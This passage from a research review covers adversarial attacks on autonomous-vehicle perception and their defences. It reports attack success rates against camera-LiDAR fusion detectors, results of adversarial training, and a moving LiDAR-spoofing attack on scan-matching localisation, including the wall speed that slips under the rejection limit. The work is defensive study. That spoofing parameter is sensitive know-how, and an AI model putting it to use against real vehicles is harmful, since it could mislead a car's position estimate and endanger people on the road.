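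On a larger set of 100 scenes, the same team compared shapes optimised while the vehicle reacted with shapes optimised along its recorded path. Only the first kind lowered average precision in closed-loop tests, by the eight points mentioned earlier. With a second driving system, again only the first kind reduced detection accuracy, but both kinds raised the jerk of the actual drive by similar amounts, from 0.315 to 0.431 and 0.424.

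Training on such shapes would take a lot of computation. Trying 100 shapes in one scene took 19.6 GPU-hours, so attacking each of 1,000 training scenes once this way would take one GPU more than two years. Reusing shapes across scenes, as the roof-object training does, would take less computation but might miss the worst cases.

### Adversarial training with a camera

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the roof-object attack to a detector that combines a camera with LiDAR. The attack adds a colour pattern to the object's shape, and the simulation renders the object consistently for both sensors. The same object has to work on every car. The table gives the share of attacks that hid the car or produced a false box somewhere in the scene.

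| Detector | Attack optimised through | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | neither (random object) | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Camera and LiDAR | LiDAR | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Camera and LiDAR | camera | 28.4% | 49.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | both | 34.7% | 49.8% |

Adding the camera made attacks through the LiDAR input much less effective, but it also gave attackers an easier input to target. On XENITH, a large set of city drives, the combined detector was more vulnerable than the LiDAR-only detector. Cameras seem to be the weak point in other sensor combinations too. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), disturbing the camera image harmed five fusion models more than disturbing the radar data did.

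Tu, Li and colleagues then trained the detector against the attack. As in the LiDAR-only study, they alternated updates of the object and the detector, but they kept the same object throughout and updated it five times for each update of the detector. This cut the overall attack success rate on XENITH from 49.8% to 15.0%. Adding layers that smooth disturbances in the image features lowered it to 10.8%, and average precision on clean data fell only from 84.6 to 84.0.

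Nearly all of this improvement came from a drop in hidden cars. With both measures in place, the share of cars that the object hid fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share of attacks that produced a false box fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. The team traces many false boxes to errors in matching pixels with LiDAR points, which training the network doesn't correct. The camera takes its picture in an instant, while the LiDAR takes about a tenth of a second to sweep around. If the match is off by a few pixels, image features from the roof object can be attached to LiDAR points far behind it.

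Cao, Wang and colleagues had less success when they retrained a camera detector against their own attack. They used the public detector YOLOv3 because Baidu does not release the training data for Apollo's own networks. With an altered bench in place of the cone, mixing attacked images into the training data reduced the attack success rate to 69%. Adversarial training with two PGD steps reduced it only to 95%, even after 900 passes through the data, probably because two steps were too few to produce an effective object.

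The effect of the 69% success rate on the road depends on whether the attack succeeds or fails independently on each scan. At 30 km/h and ten scans a second, a vehicle records about 36 scans as it drives from 35 metres to 5 metres from the bench, which is roughly the last point at which it could brake in time. If each scan gave the system an independent 31% chance of detecting the bench, the system would confirm it under the three-in-five rule in at least 74% of approaches. If the attack worked either throughout an approach or not at all, the system would confirm the bench in 31% of approaches. Only a driving test could show which figure is closer, and Cao, Wang and colleagues did not repeat their crash simulation with the retrained detector.

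None of these studies compares crashes or false stops with and without an adversarially trained LiDAR detector. Of the 2026 work, *ATLAS* scores only detections, and the camera-radar study scores only detections and depth estimates. Researchers could make the comparison in simulation by running two copies of a driving system that differ only in how the detector was trained, with an attack redesigned for each copy. They would need a fair number of varied scenes. For example, reliably showing that training had halved a crash rate of 20% would take about 200 independent runs per copy.

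### Attacking the vehicle's position

A robust detector does not protect a vehicle if the attacker targets another part of the system that uses the same scans. Many vehicles work out their position by scan matching, in which software shifts and rotates each new scan until its points line up with earlier ones. The shift that fits best gives the vehicle's movement. Scan matching does not identify which points belong to a car, so adversarial training of the detector does not protect it.

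Scan matching is fairly resistant to a fixed false wall when there are plenty of real walls around. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, therefore made the false wall move. They also gave it a flat or right-angled shape, so that the errors it causes all push the estimate in the same direction. Its speed is the critical setting. The software pairs each point with a nearby point from before and ignores pairs that are further apart than a limit $M$. To have the greatest effect without exceeding that limit, the wall should move by just under $M$ per scan:

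$$\frac{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}{T}\,\Delta t\le M,$$

where the wall moves from distance $d_{\min}$ to $d_{\max}$ in time $T$, and $\Delta t$ is the time between scans. A wall that moves from 1 to 50 metres in five seconds covers 98 centimetres per scan at ten scans a second, just within a limit of one metre. In simulation the position error was indeed largest at that speed, and with a limit of half a metre it was largest at half the speed. As in the attack on the highway tracker, the check that rejects large jumps tells the attacker how fast to move.

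Nagata and colleagues placed simulated spoofers at 100 positions along each of three routes and tested three localisation programs. A fixed spoofed wall caused an error of at least three metres in 22.8% of cases on average, and a moving one did so in 87.2%. Indoors, with a real VLP-16 LiDAR and a real spoofer, the success rate was close to 100%. The team did not let a vehicle steer by the false position, but according to earlier work they cite, an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

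Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR's estimate of movement with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and can't be affected by a laser. It combines the disagreement in direction and in speed into one score:

$$D=w_{\text{ori}}E_{\text{orientation}}+w_{\text{speed}}E_{\text{speed}}.$$

When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR position and continues on inertial data alone. After the attack, it restarts the scan matching and joins the new path to the old one. In simulation, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the attack-induced errors. The weights are hard to set for a route the developers don't know in advance. Inertial estimates also drift, so the method suits short attacks better than long ones. Sensors with random timing or pulse fingerprinting would make the attack much harder.

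### Tests on real vehicles

Tests on real vehicles have confirmed parts of these attacks, but rarely the whole chain from laser or object to driving decision. Cao, Wang and colleagues printed a full-size, altered 75-centimetre cube and manually drove a LiDAR-equipped car around it. Apollo's LiDAR detector found the altered cube in 1 of 108 scans and an ordinary one in 84 of 99. After losing access to the car, they tested camera and LiDAR together only on a model road, with a cone less than a sixth of its real size. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions.

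Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested their removal attack on a car that a person drove towards a traffic cone from five metres away at about 5 km/h. The attack erased at least 90% of the cone's points in 92.7% of cases and every point in 83.6%. Later tests reached 60 km/h, also with a human driver. Autoware controlled the vehicle in the phantom-wall and mirror tests, but the phantom-wall test used no trained detector, so it can't show what adversarial training would have changed.

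All of these experiments used the researchers' own vehicles, sensors or simulators, and none involved an attack on a vehicle in public service.
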